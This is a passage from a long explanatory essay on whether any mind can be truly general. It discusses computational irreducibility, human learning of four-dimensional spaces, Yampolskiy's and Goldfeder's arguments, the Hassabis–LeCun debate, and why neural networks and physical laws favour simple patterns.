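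Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, partly because some reflective oracles are limit-computable. This means that a program's successive guesses at the oracle's answers can eventually settle on the right ones, though nobody can tell when. The result is better than any that researchers have proved for AIXI itself. However, the agent still needs unlimited computing power and has to know every consequence of its beliefs. It is also unclear how the theory would treat an agent that improves its own design. And the method achieves consistency by giving up certainty, since the best possible prediction for some machines that consult the oracle is 50%.

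Reflective oracles therefore repair the ideal of the second reading, which assumes unlimited time and memory. They don't help a physical mind, which needs time and memory to work out the consequences of what it knows.

### Processes that have no shortcut

Working out what a process will do can take as long as waiting for it to happen. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can reach its outcome with much less work than running it step by step. His best-known examples are cellular automata, rows of cells that all update at the same time by a fixed rule.

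Under the rule that Wolfram numbered 110, each cell is 0 or 1. Its next value is 1 if the cell or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all 1. In every other case it is 0. Starting from a single 1, with only 0s on either side, the first eight rows are

```
00000001
00000011
00000111
00001101
00011111
00110001
01110011
11010111
```

Some starting rows are easy to predict, such as a row of all 0s, which never changes. But rule 110 is Turing-universal, so a starting row can encode any program, and the program's result can be read from later rows. A method that could always predict distant rows with little computation would speed up every program, but computer scientists have proved that some programs can't be sped up very much.

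A mind outside the automaton could still predict its future by running rule 110 on a faster machine. A mind inside the world it predicts can do this for small parts of that world but not for the whole, because any faster machine it built would be part of the process it was trying to predict.

### Coarse patterns and the fourth reading

Minds rarely need to predict every detail. An office contains roughly 10^25 air molecules, and *Prediction* (2010) notes that each one's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. The temperature of the office is still easy to predict.

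Irreducible automata can have simple large-scale behaviour too. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells into larger cells, looked at them only every few steps, and searched for a new rule for the larger cells. According to *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008), simplifying the starting row and then applying the new rule must give the same result as running the original automaton and simplifying at the end. Israeli and Goldenfeld found rules that meet this condition for automata in every class of Wolfram's classification. At this scale, even rule 110 becomes a much simpler system that is easy to predict.

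The simplified rule can leave out what someone wants to know. If the cells encode a program, its output might depend on a single cell that the grouping erases. Finding a useful way to simplify a system is also difficult.

Even so, the reply defends the fourth reading against the arguments about size and irreducibility. No physically possible mind could list where every molecule in the office will be in an hour, so failing to do it doesn't make a mind less general on that reading.

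Limiting predictions to coarse facts doesn't avoid Wolpert's theorems, because the answers that Bob and Alice can't both predict are single bits, the coarsest facts possible. If the fourth reading covers every fact that some mind could predict in advance, no mind satisfies it, since a well-placed observer could predict an answer that the mind itself would get wrong. The theorems don't refute the reading if it covers only regularities. For example, the mapmaker knows that the builders build a road wherever the map doesn't show one, but can't use that rule to publish a correct map.

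## How far human pattern recognition reaches

The limits discussed so far apply to any physical mind. Goertzel uses his high-dimensional maze to argue that humans in particular generalize badly beyond the three dimensions they live in.

### What makes the maze hard

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ben Goertzel* (2020), Goertzel described a 750-dimensional maze and said that the brain has no 750-dimensional map in it. His maze had 275 dimensions on The Jim Rutt Show and 977 when he returned to the show.

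A junction in a flat maze has up to four ways to go, and each extra dimension adds two, so a junction in 275 dimensions can have 550. The number of cells grows much faster. A 275-dimensional grid only two cells wide in each dimension has 2^275 cells, or about 6 × 10^82.

If nothing indicates which cell holds the exit, a searcher has to check half the cells on average. Lloyd's "ultimate laptop", a kilogram of matter that computes as fast as physics allows, would need about 2 × 10^24 years to do this at one operation per cell, more than 100 trillion times the age of the universe. The observable universe's 10^120 operations since the Big Bang would be enough to search this grid, but not one three cells wide with the same number of dimensions, which would have about 10^131 cells. In 977 dimensions, even a grid two cells wide has about 10^294 cells, and Grover's quantum search would still take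 10^147 steps.

A mind that gets lost in a maze like this hasn't missed any pattern, and every other physical mind would get lost too. So we can learn something about humans from the example only if the maze has some structure to exploit. Even then, the maze may be easy. If the two-cell grid has no inner walls and the exit is in the corner opposite the entrance, anyone who knew this could reach the exit in 275 steps by moving once along each dimension, in any order.

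Other structured mazes would be hard for a person and easy for a computer. Suppose someone has to follow a long, winding corridor through 275 dimensions and then point straight back to the start. This only requires a running total of the distance travelled along each dimension, which any computer can keep, but few people could hold 275 totals in their heads.

### Finding the way in four dimensions

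Aflalo and Graziano's *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans* (2008) tested five adults on the corridor task in four dimensions. The participants practised on their own computers, typically for 15 minutes to an hour a day over several weeks. Each maze was a corridor with three right-angle bends. One bend went left or right, one went up or down, and one went in a fourth direction, called "hot" or "cold" and tinted red or blue. At the end, the participants had to point to the start, which was out of sight. Someone who pointed at random would be wrong by 90° on average.

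The players couldn't treat heat as an extra label, like a smell, because they could only move forwards or backwards and had to turn at every bend. Each turn mixed the dimensions, so a stretch of corridor that had been on a player's left might later be above them or on their hot side.

A player who understood only three dimensions could still do fairly well by ignoring the first stretch of corridor and pointing to the start of the second. If all four stretches are equally long, this gives an error of exactly 30°. In the actual mazes, where the lengths varied, a simulated player that did this perfectly had an average error of 28°, so only an average error below 28° is good evidence of four-dimensional ability.

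| Player | Time in 4-D mazes | Error in first ten | Error in last ten | Error in last ten 3-D mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 323 minutes | 97.2° | 15.7° | 17.0° |
| 2 | 189 minutes | 78.6° | 15.6° | 13.3° |
| 3 | 98 minutes | 64.3° | 7.6° | 11.6° |
| 4 | 242 minutes | 62.1° | 16.8° | 6.6° |
| 5 | 215 minutes | 72.5° | 28.1° | 14.8° |

Four of the five players beat the 28° mark. The first player's error fell to about 46° within 20 mazes, stayed there for more than a hundred, and then dropped to about 16°. The third player reached a similar stage after about 30 mazes. The fifth gave up after about 160 mazes without beating 28°, and nobody knows whether more practice would have helped.

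Aflalo and Graziano suggest that the brain navigates with general rules for handling distances and turns, instead of a built-in map of three-dimensional space. If they are right, the lack of a 750-dimensional map does not fully explain why humans fail in Goertzel's maze. Nobody is born with a four-dimensional map either, yet four people learned to navigate in four dimensions within a few hours.

Five people is a very small sample, though, and they may not have been seeing in four dimensions. *Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces* (Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh, 2020), a review of the research, reports an objection from the psychologist Ranxiao Frances Wang that players can solve the task by algebra. They would keep four running totals and track how each turn relabels the directions, without picturing the space. This objection matters less for the question of generality than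 for a theory of perception, because a player who does the algebra correctly has still learned how the space works.

### Seeing four-dimensional shapes

Other experiments come closer to testing perception. In *Human four-dimensional spatial intuition in virtual reality*, Ambinder, Wang and Crowell (2009) tested four adults with four-dimensional versions of the tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. When an ordinary tetrahedron passes through a flat sheet, its cross-section is a flat shape that grows, shrinks and vanishes. The participants similarly saw a series of three-dimensional slices of each four-dimensional shape, and judged the distance between two of its corners or the orientation of one of its surfaces. They never learned whether their answers were right. According to Ogmen and colleagues, the true values accounted for between 29% and 81% of the variation in the answers,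 depending on the person and the task.

Wang later pointed out that a distance is one-dimensional and an angle two-dimensional, even in a four-dimensional object. So she asked three adults to estimate hypervolume, the four-dimensional counterpart of volume, and their estimates again rose with the true values. Other researchers dispute whether even this task requires a four-dimensional mental picture.

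Ogmen and colleagues describe a larger study in which 12 young adults had up to three hours to explore a hypercube, the four-dimensional version of a cube, and then had to navigate between points around it. Eight of them reached at least 70% of the checkpoints, three did poorly and one dropped out. Researchers at UC Irvine also found that some people, but not all, learned to take four-dimensional rotations into account.

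He, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Perception of rigidity in three- and four-dimensional spaces*, showed students pairs of moving wire-frame hypercubes in a virtual-reality headset. In each pair, one hypercube kept its shape as it turned and the other deformed, and the students had to pick the rigid one. Five students who could move their heads were right about 91% of the time, compared with about 97% for ordinary cubes. The researchers had excluded a sixth, whose score was close to guessing. They call the result "3 1/2 D perception", because the students could use four-dimensional information but gave no evidence of fully experiencing a four-dimensional world. Even that label may overstate the students' ability, because the deformations ran along the three ordinary axes and the students might have noticed some of them without working out the four-dimensional shape.

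Judging by these studies, many adults can probably learn to use a fourth dimension, but they are much less likely to come to see it as they see the other three. The studies involved few people, mostly students, and none went beyond four dimensions. What worked for the fourth dimension may not work for many more dimensions, because every rotation involves a pair of directions, and the number of pairs grows from 3 in three dimensions to 6 in four and 37,675 in 275.

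### Relating several variables at once

People can also run out of capacity on problems that aren't spatial. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure more than a placebo does, and the difference is greater in old patients than in young ones. Statisticians call this a two-way interaction, because the effect of the drug depends on age. If age changes the drug's effect more in women than in men, that is a three-way interaction. If this difference between women and men is greater when patients take the drug with a meal, that is a four-way interaction. If the meal increases the difference more in smokers than in nonsmokers, that is a five-way interaction. Each step is simple, but by the fifth variable it is hard to keep the whole relationship in mind.

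Graeme Halford and colleagues measured this in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They recruited 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced with this kind of data, and asked them to interpret interactions shown as bar charts. They tried to vary only the complexity of the problems. For instance, they compared one four-way interaction with two three-way interactions, so that both involved about the same amount of text and the same number of bars.

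People were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and did no better than chance with five-way ones. The researchers concluded that people can process at most about four variables together. Confidence fell along with accuracy, according to the University of Queensland (2005). Halford warned that an overloaded worker may switch to a simpler version of the task and make the wrong decision.

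This limit applies only when someone has to consider all the variables together. People can plan a wedding because most everyday problems with many variables can be split into smaller problems. The limit also doesn't prove that nobody could learn a fifth spatial dimension, since spatial dimensions and statistical variables may make different demands on the brain. But it is a reason to expect trouble well before 275.

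A five-way interaction is very simple for a computer to detect. If each variable has two values, there are 32 bars. The computer, or a person with a pencil, can add up the 16 bars for which an even number of variables have their second value, subtract the other 16, and check whether the result differs from zero.

### Patterns that resemble the human world

Some patterns are easier for people to see than others that are mathematically just as strong. Suppose each cell in a 64 by 64 grid is black or white, and every two by two block must contain an even number of white cells. Someone can fill in the top row and the left column freely, which is 127 cells, and the rule then fixes the other 3,969. A similar rule for L-shaped groups of three cells also leaves 127 cells free, so both rules save the same number of bits.

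Ann Hermundstad and colleagues (2014), in *Variance Predicts Salience in Central Sensory Processing*, measured how strong many such regularities must be before people can tell a texture from random dots. People noticed the four-cell regularity more easily than the three-cell ones. The researchers also measured the same regularities in photographs of natural scenes. People were generally most sensitive to the regularities that varied most from one part of a scene to another, and so carried the most information about what was there. This relationship held across dozens of measurements. Human vision seems to be sensitive to the patterns that were useful to detect in nature, as one would expect if evolution shaped its inductive bias.

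In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Rachit Dubey and colleagues examined the biases people bring to a new task. They built a simple game with ladders, spikes, enemies and a key, then made versions that looked different but had the same rules and layout. Some versions replaced the recognisable objects with plain coloured blocks. Others changed how the ladders looked or gave empty space the same kind of texture as the objects. People typically finished the original game in about two minutes but took more than 20 when the researchers removed enough of the familiar cues. Most of the changes made much less difference to a computer program that learned the game by trial and error, though it needed far more practice than people did on the original.

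So people learned the original game quickly because they already knew most of what it required, not because they are good at learning games in general. Without their usual assumptions, they were much slower but could still finish the disguised versions.

The AI researcher François Chollet gives another example, which Yampolskiy quotes. People are good at drawing a short route through a set of points on a page. When they have to find the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point not yet visited. Reversing the goal requires only a small change to a program, but it leaves a person with an unfamiliar kind of problem.

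### The scrambled optic nerve

LeCun's thought experiment in the AI Podcast interview removes the spatial order of visual signals, which is even more basic than ladders and objects. He imagines cutting a baby's optic nerve and reconnecting its million fibres to the brain in a fixed random order. He is certain that the child would never learn to see as well as other people do. Neurons in the visual cortex connect mostly to nearby neurons, and signals from two points close together in the world would now arrive far apart in the cortex. LeCun says that the brain's wiring relies on the "locality of the real world".

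All the original information still reaches the child's brain. The number of possible orders has more than five million digits, but specifying one takes only about 18.5 million bits, roughly as much data as a large photograph. A learner can find the right order without trying every possibility. In most scenes, neighbouring points have similar brightness, so their fibres will usually be active together. A computer could count how often each pair of fibres is active together, then place those with the highest counts side by side. A million fibres make about half a trillion pairs, which a modern computer can manage.

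In a small-scale experiment in 2007, Nicolas Le Roux, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues found that about a thousand images were enough to recover the approximate layout of about a thousand scrambled pixels.

The thought experiment is therefore a better argument for human specialization than LeCun's count of functions. Nearly all the functions he counts have no pattern, while the scrambled nerve has one that a computer can find. If LeCun is right about the child, a human brain would miss a regularity that another physical mind would find, which is the possibility at issue in the fourth reading.

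However, LeCun gives only an argument from anatomy, and no one could ethically perform the operation. Experiments with inverting goggles are a much milder test. Ogmen and colleagues describe people who wore goggles that turned everything upside down and became skilled enough to cycle through city streets, though in general the world never came to look the right way up. These goggles keep neighbouring points next to each other, so they provide only weak evidence about the effect of scrambling the fibres. They do suggest that people can learn to act on distorted vision without learning to see normally. The child might similarly learn to make some use of the scrambled signals, and LeCun claims only that it would never see as well as other people.

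LeCun also argues that humans feel general because we judge ourselves only on tasks we can imagine, and we can't imagine those beyond our comprehension. This argument has some merit, but his own example counts against the strong version. People can precisely describe a scrambled optic nerve or a 275-dimensional maze and write programs to deal with them, even though they can't do either task by eye.

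### Yampolskiy's argument

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy formalizes examples like these in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (2021), which sets out to prove that humans are not general intelligences. The argument has three steps.

1. An agent is general only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn.
2. Some agents can learn things that no human without a computer can learn efficiently.
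3. Therefore humans are not general.

For the second step, Yampolskiy notes that narrow AI systems could already estimate what a person's face looks like from a recording of their voice, extract passwords from the sound of typing, and predict from a photograph of the retina a person's sex, age and whether they smoked. He expects a true AGI to see patterns "where humans see nothing but noise".

The retina is the best of these examples because the photograph is an ordinary picture, so people don't miss the regularity for lack of the right sense organ. It is a real regularity of this universe, and a physical system found it when people had not. By contrast, eavesdropping through the vibrations of a light bulb, another of his examples, depends partly on having a suitable detector.

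But the fact that a program has learned something doesn't show that people couldn't. To show that, someone would have to train people seriously and see them fail, because a task that looks impossible to a beginner may take only a few hours of practice. Yampolskiy reports no such experiments. He quotes Chollet's statement that humans are "effectively unable to handle 4D and higher", although Aflalo and Graziano had published evidence more than a decade earlier that people can learn to navigate in four dimensions.

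Yampolskiy recognizes that it is hard to know what humans can't learn. He proposes estimating how fast people learn a task and checking whether 120 years, a generous human lifespan, would be enough. An arbitrary yes-or-no function of 32 inputs has about 4.3 billion cases. A person who read one case every second, without sleeping, would see only about 3.8 billion in 120 years. A computer can store the answers for all 4.3 billion cases in half a gigabyte. For this task, the test establishes a limit on memorizing rather than on recognizing patterns.

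The first step causes a bigger problem. Yampolskiy describes a true AGI as a superset of all possible narrow AIs. Those would include one for every possible seed of a pseudorandom generator, and no physical mind could store all the seeds. If "anything that another agent can learn" includes the sequences the seeds produce, Yampolskiy's AGI can't exist either. He does say that an AGI's range covers what is "efficiently learnable", which might be meant to exclude these sequences, but whether it does depends heavily on who has to learn efficiently and what they know at the start.

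So his argument supports a weaker conclusion than its place in the paper's title suggests, which is that there are probably learnable patterns in this world that some machines recognise and unaided humans don't. This is enough to rule out an unaided human as a totally general mind on the fourth reading, but it doesn't show that any machine would be one.

### What paper and computers add

Considering only unaided humans leaves out most of what people have achieved in high dimensions. Mathematicians have long asked how densely equal spheres can fill a space. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska found the answer for eight dimensions, and soon after, she and four colleagues found it for 24. In the best eight-dimensional arrangement, the spheres fill about 25% of the space and each one touches 240 others.

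Nobody has to picture this in order to check some of it. A point in eight dimensions is a list of eight numbers, and the distance between two points comes from Pythagoras's theorem with eight squares instead of two. Put one sphere's centre at the point where all eight numbers are 0. The centres of the spheres that touch it are of two kinds:

- Two of the numbers are 1 or −1 and the other six are 0. There are 28 ways to choose the two positions and 4 ways to choose the signs, which gives 112 spheres.
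- Every number is 1/2 or −1/2, with an even number of minus signs. This gives 128 spheres.

In both cases the squares of the eight coordinates add up to 2, so all 240 centres are at the same distance, √2, from the first. A reader with no intuition for eight-dimensional space can confirm this in a few minutes.

The same approach works for the corridor in 275 dimensions. A person could keep the 275 running totals on paper, together with a list of which direction currently counts as forwards, left, up and so on. Each right-angle turn changes only two entries in that list. This is the kind of slow and cumbersome method that Pennachin and Goertzel say humans rely on outside their specialities, but it would give the right answer. The written record can serve as the map that, in Goertzel's explanation, the brain lacks.

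Paper doesn't help in a maze without structure, where there are still 6 × 10^82 cells to search. Mathematicians have also not always found structure where it exists. Eight and 24 dimensions allow unusually symmetrical arrangements of spheres, and Viazovska's method depends on special functions that fit those arrangements exactly. For most other high dimensions, nobody knows the densest packing.

Speed is another problem. With enough paper, a person could in principle work through any program by hand, including the one that reads retinas. If that program needed five billion multiplications for one photograph, and each took ten seconds, the work would take about 1,600 years, far too long to be of any use to the patient. Yampolskiy similarly says that even people with simple calculators are no match for such problems.

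A computer removes the problem of speed, but it also takes over the recognising. A mathematician working on paper carries out each step herself and usually understands why it works, whereas a doctor who runs the retina program only reads the result after the program has found the regularity. It seems reasonable to credit humanity with the discovery, since people built the computer and chose what to train it on. But the doctor may look at the photograph again, knowing that the patient smokes, and still see no sign of smoking.

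## How general a finite learner can be in a world with structure

A person with enough paper can in principle work through any program by hand. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a similar point in December 2025 in a public argument with Yann LeCun. LeCun had said on a podcast that general intelligence doesn't exist, that the term refers to human-level intelligence, and that people only seem general to themselves. Hassabis replied on X, as The Decoder reported, that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

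### The argument from Turing-universality

Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialize somewhat in the kind of data it learns from. He still counts a system as general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He says human brains and large AI models qualify because they are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is a simple computer with an unlimited memory tape, and a universal one can run any program.

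In his answer on X, LeCun agreed that a trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper is Turing-universal, but said that such a person would be horribly inefficient at most computational problems. If a chess program examines 100 million positions in a second, a person who takes ten seconds over each position would need about 32 years to do the same work, so the theoretical ability would be no use in an actual game.

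A brain without paper to write on has a finite number of states, so it can't run every program, and neither can a laptop. Two months later, Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues wrote that even approximate universality is "far from an obvious fact" about brains.

A bigger problem for Hassabis is that a machine that can run any program can't necessarily learn any pattern. A programmable pocket calculator is Turing-universal apart from its limited memory, yet it learns nothing until someone types in a program that learns. Rule 110, the row of cells with a simple updating rule, is Turing-universal too. A better program won't solve the problem, because Putnam proved that no program can learn every computable pattern.

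Hassabis's claim is therefore false if it means that one fixed learning program would eventually learn every computable pattern. It is true if it means that someone could give the system a program to predict any particular computable pattern, but that is also true of the calculator. A claim between these two is also true, namely that a person with unlimited patience could follow Legg's short predictor on paper and learn every sequence that some program produces quickly enough.

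### What the two sides disagree about

LeCun said the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. A month later, he and Hassabis gave separate talks at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Fortune (2026) reported that both doubted that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are a path to human-level intelligence. Hassabis said current systems were "nowhere near" it.

This is hard to reconcile with Hassabis's argument from Turing machines, because he had named large AI models alongside brains as approximate Turing machines. If that were enough for general intelligence, those models would already have it. In an earlier definition, which Goldfeder and colleagues quote, he asked for a system that can do almost any cognitive task humans can. That is a much harder test for today's machines, but it does not cover everything computable.

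The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego concluded in a comment in *Nature* in early 2026 that the same kind of system already has general intelligence. According to an account by Erika Johnson for the university, they require strong performance in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, but not perfection, a human-like design or mastery of every task. An octopus can control its eight arms independently and a person can't, but we don't usually deny that people have general intelligence for that reason.

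Chen and his colleagues sort the evidence into three levels. The first includes adequate conversation, the second includes gold medals at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving, and the third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They think the best language models have reached the first two, and that few humans reach the third.

This is a good argument against anyone who calls people general but won't call a machine general because of a few failures. It doesn't work against LeCun, who calls neither general. The levels may also leave out something ordinary people can do. The Decoder reported that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini program, would probably, seven years earlier, have called today's models AGI, but thinks they still can't learn from experience.

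The argument about chess is partly factual. LeCun says people are terrible at chess because they lack the memory to explore the tree of possible moves. Hassabis finds it amazing that people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

The invention of chess is weak evidence for generality, since people naturally invent games that people can play. Airliners are better evidence, because nobody chose the laws of aerodynamics to suit the human brain. But people know only about the laws they have found, so even a long list of scientific successes doesn't show what fraction of the findable laws it contains.

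### Speed of adaptation instead of generality

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to stop using generality as its goal. They distinguish two reasons for calling humans general: an ordinary educated person can do many different things, and people can specialize in almost anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They reject both as circular, because each defines generality in human terms and then uses humans as the model of it.

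Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever. He shows how far a human can adapt to chess, yet a programmer can write software that beats him without much difficulty. They also note that some animals are much better than people at echolocation, finding objects by their echoes. Some blind people learn to do this by clicking their tongues, though far less precisely than bats. Both examples concern how well people can do something, not whether they can learn it at all.

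The paper proposes that a definition of the field's goal should be achievable, consistent and measurable. It argues that Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is not achievable because no finite system could perform strongly in every computable world, and that definitions based on human abilities are inconsistent because they call something general that isn't. It also argues that OpenAI's definition, which asks for systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, is not measurable because the list of tasks to test keeps growing.

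Their replacement is "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has this intelligence if it can learn to do better than humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly the system learns new tasks.

This goal is broader than several of the definitions they reject. It is achievable only because it is limited to "useful" tasks, which excludes most tasks beyond human ability, and they leave open what counts as useful. Goertzel's pragmatic general intelligence also gives more weight to the tasks that matter to an agent but keeps the word "general", so this part of the proposal is mostly a change of name.

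Measuring learning speed is a more substantial change, but the result depends on what the system already knows. If one program learns a new game in an hour and another takes a week, the first might be a better learner, or its developers might have trained it on a thousand similar games. Chollet's definition of intelligence, which Goldfeder and colleagues consider the closest to theirs, accounts for this prior knowledge and experience.

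The factual question is how much a system loses by being broad. Goldfeder and colleagues expect a system that both predicts the shapes of proteins and folds laundry to do worse at each than a specialist. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-shape predictor, succeeded because its designers concentrated on that one problem. Training a system on many tasks can also hurt performance when the tasks compete for the same capacity.

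But they allow that a system might match the specialists if it sends each piece of input to one of several specialized parts, as some large AI models do. This weakens the conclusion, because its users would have a single system that did many things well, even if its parts were narrow.

The history of computer vision also suggests that one kind of learner can serve many purposes. Ebtekar and colleagues describe how convolutional neural networks replaced programs with hand-designed rules for recognising objects. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training. A convolutional network builds in little more than the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. More recently, networks with even weaker assumptions have largely replaced convolutional ones.

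Goldfeder and colleagues accept this trend, but reply that a system can need less knowledge about proteins and still need to focus on them. This distinction is fair, and it leaves room for specialist systems that all use the same general method of learning.

### Why the physical world is learnable

Neither side's account of "general" explains why a finite learner succeeds as often as it does. Nearly all possible functions have no pattern, so the explanation must lie partly in the world's structure. In 2017 Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick argued that the laws of physics make many problems far easier than they could have been. They emphasized three properties.

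- **Low order.** In the basic equations, each term combines only a few quantities. The standard theory of particle physics needs no more than four at a time.
- **Locality.** Things directly affect only what is close to them.
- **Symmetry.** The same laws apply in different places and directions.

The 20-by-20 grid of black and white squares from the section on physical limits can illustrate how structure reduces the number of quantities a learner has to estimate. Suppose a process produces some of these pictures more often than others. Physicists often calculate how likely a state is from its energy, which is a sum of separate terms. The fewer terms there are, the fewer numbers a learner has to estimate.

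| What the learner can assume about the process | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.6 × 10^120 |
| Each term involves at most four squares | 1,061,406,900 |
| Each term involves at most two squares | 80,200 |
| The two squares must also be next to each other | 1,160 |
| The same terms also apply everywhere on the grid | 3 |

Of the last three numbers, one is for single squares, one for horizontal pairs and one for vertical pairs. This is a version of the Ising model, which physicists use to study magnets. A mind would need more memory than the observable universe contains to store the first row's numbers, but very little to store the last three.

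Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick also argue that the world tends to produce data in a series of fairly simple stages. This favours networks with many layers, in which each layer works on the results of the one before. For example, four units can approximately multiply two numbers, so a layered network can multiply 20 numbers with 19 groups of four, or 76 units. They proved that a network of the usual kind with only one layer between input and output needs at least 2^20 units, about a million, to multiply 20 numbers to any desired accuracy.

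LeCun used the same contrast against Hassabis. A network with a single hidden layer can approximate any function if it is large enough, but for most interesting functions it would have to be impractically large. Likewise, he argued, a person with unlimited paper can run any program, but seldom in a reasonable time.

Simple laws don't guarantee that everything is learnable. Computers running pseudorandom generators and computationally irreducible processes both obey local, symmetric laws. Learners succeed because a lot of what they care about, such as the temperature of a room, depends on large-scale regularities.

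### Why networks find simple patterns

Simple patterns in the world help only a learner that tends to look for them. Goldblum and colleagues, whose theorem about random labels appeared earlier, argue that neural networks and real data both tend toward low complexity. They applied networks designed for images to various tables of unrelated data, and the networks could still compress the labels. They also found that language models, even untrained ones with random weights, are more likely to generate sequences with short descriptions.

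Ebtekar and colleagues call it misleading to explain the success of neural networks, as people often do, by saying that they can approximate any function. A histogram can do the same, they point out, yet nobody expects it to recognise faces. Even if a network can represent every function, something must still lead it to a good one rather than to one of the countless bad ones that fit the same data.

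One possible reason comes from a 2024 result by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues about networks with random weights. As a simplified example, suppose a machine has 20 switches, and each combination of settings makes it compute some function. It computes function A whenever five particular switches are set correctly, whatever the positions of the other 15, so 2^15, or 32,768, combinations produce A. It computes function B only when all 20 are set correctly, so one combination produces B. If both functions fit the data, someone who tries settings at random will find A 32,768 times as often as B.

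Solomonoff induction gives the same advantage to a program that is 15 bits shorter. Buzaglo and colleagues proved something similar for wide networks, where a disproportionate share of the possible weights produce functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Other researchers found that when they chose weights at random until a network fit its training data, the network also did well on new data.

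Ebtekar and colleagues note that narrow networks are closely related to short programs but not identical to them, and that nobody knows yet whether the bias extends to short programs in general. It is also unclear how much the bias matters for the methods engineers use, which adjust the weights step by step.

A deeper objection to Goldblum and colleagues' explanation is that complexity depends on the language used to describe something. The evidence that preferring low complexity works also consists of past successes, so relying on it brings back Hume's problem of induction. The objection is right about justification. But the fourth reading concerns what a mind could find in the actual universe, and for that it is enough that the universe has these regularities, even if no one could have known so in advance.

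### Goertzel's mirror

Goertzel attributes the success of limited minds to a match between the mind and its surroundings. Under his Mind-World Correspondence Principle, as Goertzel and Monroe summarize it, a complex system with limited resources can be generally intelligent in a complex environment only if its internal dynamics display many of the same high-level patterns as the environment.

Hierarchy is their simplest example. Our part of the universe is full of large structures made of smaller ones, and they think this is why hierarchical processing is useful to the brain. The network that multiplies 20 numbers with 76 units is a small, precise case of this, because its layers match the structure of the problem.

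Another example is the need to communicate in shared surroundings, which Goertzel thinks is largely why human intelligence evolved. He thinks this need biased the brain towards programs that handle memories of events, facts, skills and sensations in a roughly human way. A mind that evolved alone in a different kind of world might find quite different programs simple.

The principle is plausible, but "many of the same high-level patterns" is too vague to refute easily. The principle also leaves open when the match between mind and world has to arise. If evolution has to supply it, a limited mind will do badly in any world very different from the one that shaped it. A mind can be much more general if it can build the match after entering a new world. Researchers can study this in experiments with neural networks, because they can choose the worlds the networks learn from.

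### Random programs, mixed-up pictures and impossible languages

In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, trained networks to predict each symbol in a sequence from the ones before it. The training sequences were 256 symbols long and came from random programs, each with a time limit so that the halting problem didn't arise. Since random generation produces short programs more often than long ones, a network that predicts such data well has to behave somewhat like Solomonoff induction.

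The researchers then tested the networks on new sequences without changing the weights, so a network could learn about a new sequence only from the symbols it had just read. AI researchers call this in-context learning. Larger networks generally did better, and networks trained on the random programs also made useful predictions about other families of sequences.

Ebtekar and colleagues mention two successors from 2026. Aditya Cowsik and colleagues made the source of the programs evolve along with the network that learns from them. A group led by Shaw trained a network to approximate a related principle, under which the best explanation is the one that minimizes the total length of the explanation and the data encoded using it.

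These networks are not universal in the sense of the second reading. A trained network is a program, so Putnam's argument gives a computable sequence that the network will never learn. Ebtekar and colleagues add that success on new inputs can't come from the training data alone. A network could fit all those data and still behave arbitrarily on other inputs, so its success must come partly from the bias it had before training.

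An earlier experiment, by Louis Kirsch and colleagues in 2022, resembles LeCun's scrambled optic nerve. They made many learning tasks from one set of pictures of handwritten digits. For each task, they mixed all the pixels together by a random formula and shuffled the labels, so that every 3 might count as a 7. The network saw a series of mixed-up pictures with their labels and had to label the next one.

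When trained on too few tasks, the network memorized them. With roughly ten thousand or more, it learned a general method that also worked on new mixtures and other kinds of pictures. The network was a transformer, the type behind today's language models, and its design included no information about which pixels had been neighbours. So a learner doesn't need the brain's built-in assumption of locality to learn from mixed-up pictures.

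The task was easier than it looks, though, because a random mixture of this kind usually changes the distance between two pictures by only a few per cent. A learner can therefore do well by giving each new picture the label of the most similar earlier one, without working out what the original looked like. The child in LeCun's example would have to learn to see, which is much harder.

Languages that no human community speaks are another test. Noam Chomsky and others had claimed that language models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones, and so we can't learn much about human language from them. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this by training copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on about 100 million words of English altered by various rules. One rule removed a verb's ending and put a marker four words later, which would turn "she opens the old kitchen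 window" into "she open the old kitchen window S". No known human language has a rule that depends on counting words like this.

The model learned ordinary English more efficiently than it learned the altered versions. Part of the difference was inevitable, because random word order makes a language harder for any learner to predict. But the model also had more trouble with some rules that lose no information, such as the one based on counting words.

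Later studies gave mixed results. In 2025 Xiulin Yang and colleagues tested GPT-2 on 12 languages and found that it usually learned a real language more easily than its altered versions, but that some altered languages were easier than some real ones. Imry Ziv and colleagues, who tried a wider set of languages and alterations, found that the model usually learned the real and altered versions equally easily. The linguist Tim Hunter objected that the original comparison didn't test the feature of human grammar that matters most to Chomsky's side, that it works on nested phrases and not on strings of words.

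A failure to distinguish the two kinds of language would suggest that the network is a more general learner. If Ziv and colleagues are right, GPT-2 lacks a bias that helps children learn human languages, and it can learn some languages that children probably couldn't. It was also trained on far more words than a child hears, so its broader ability may make it learn more slowly.

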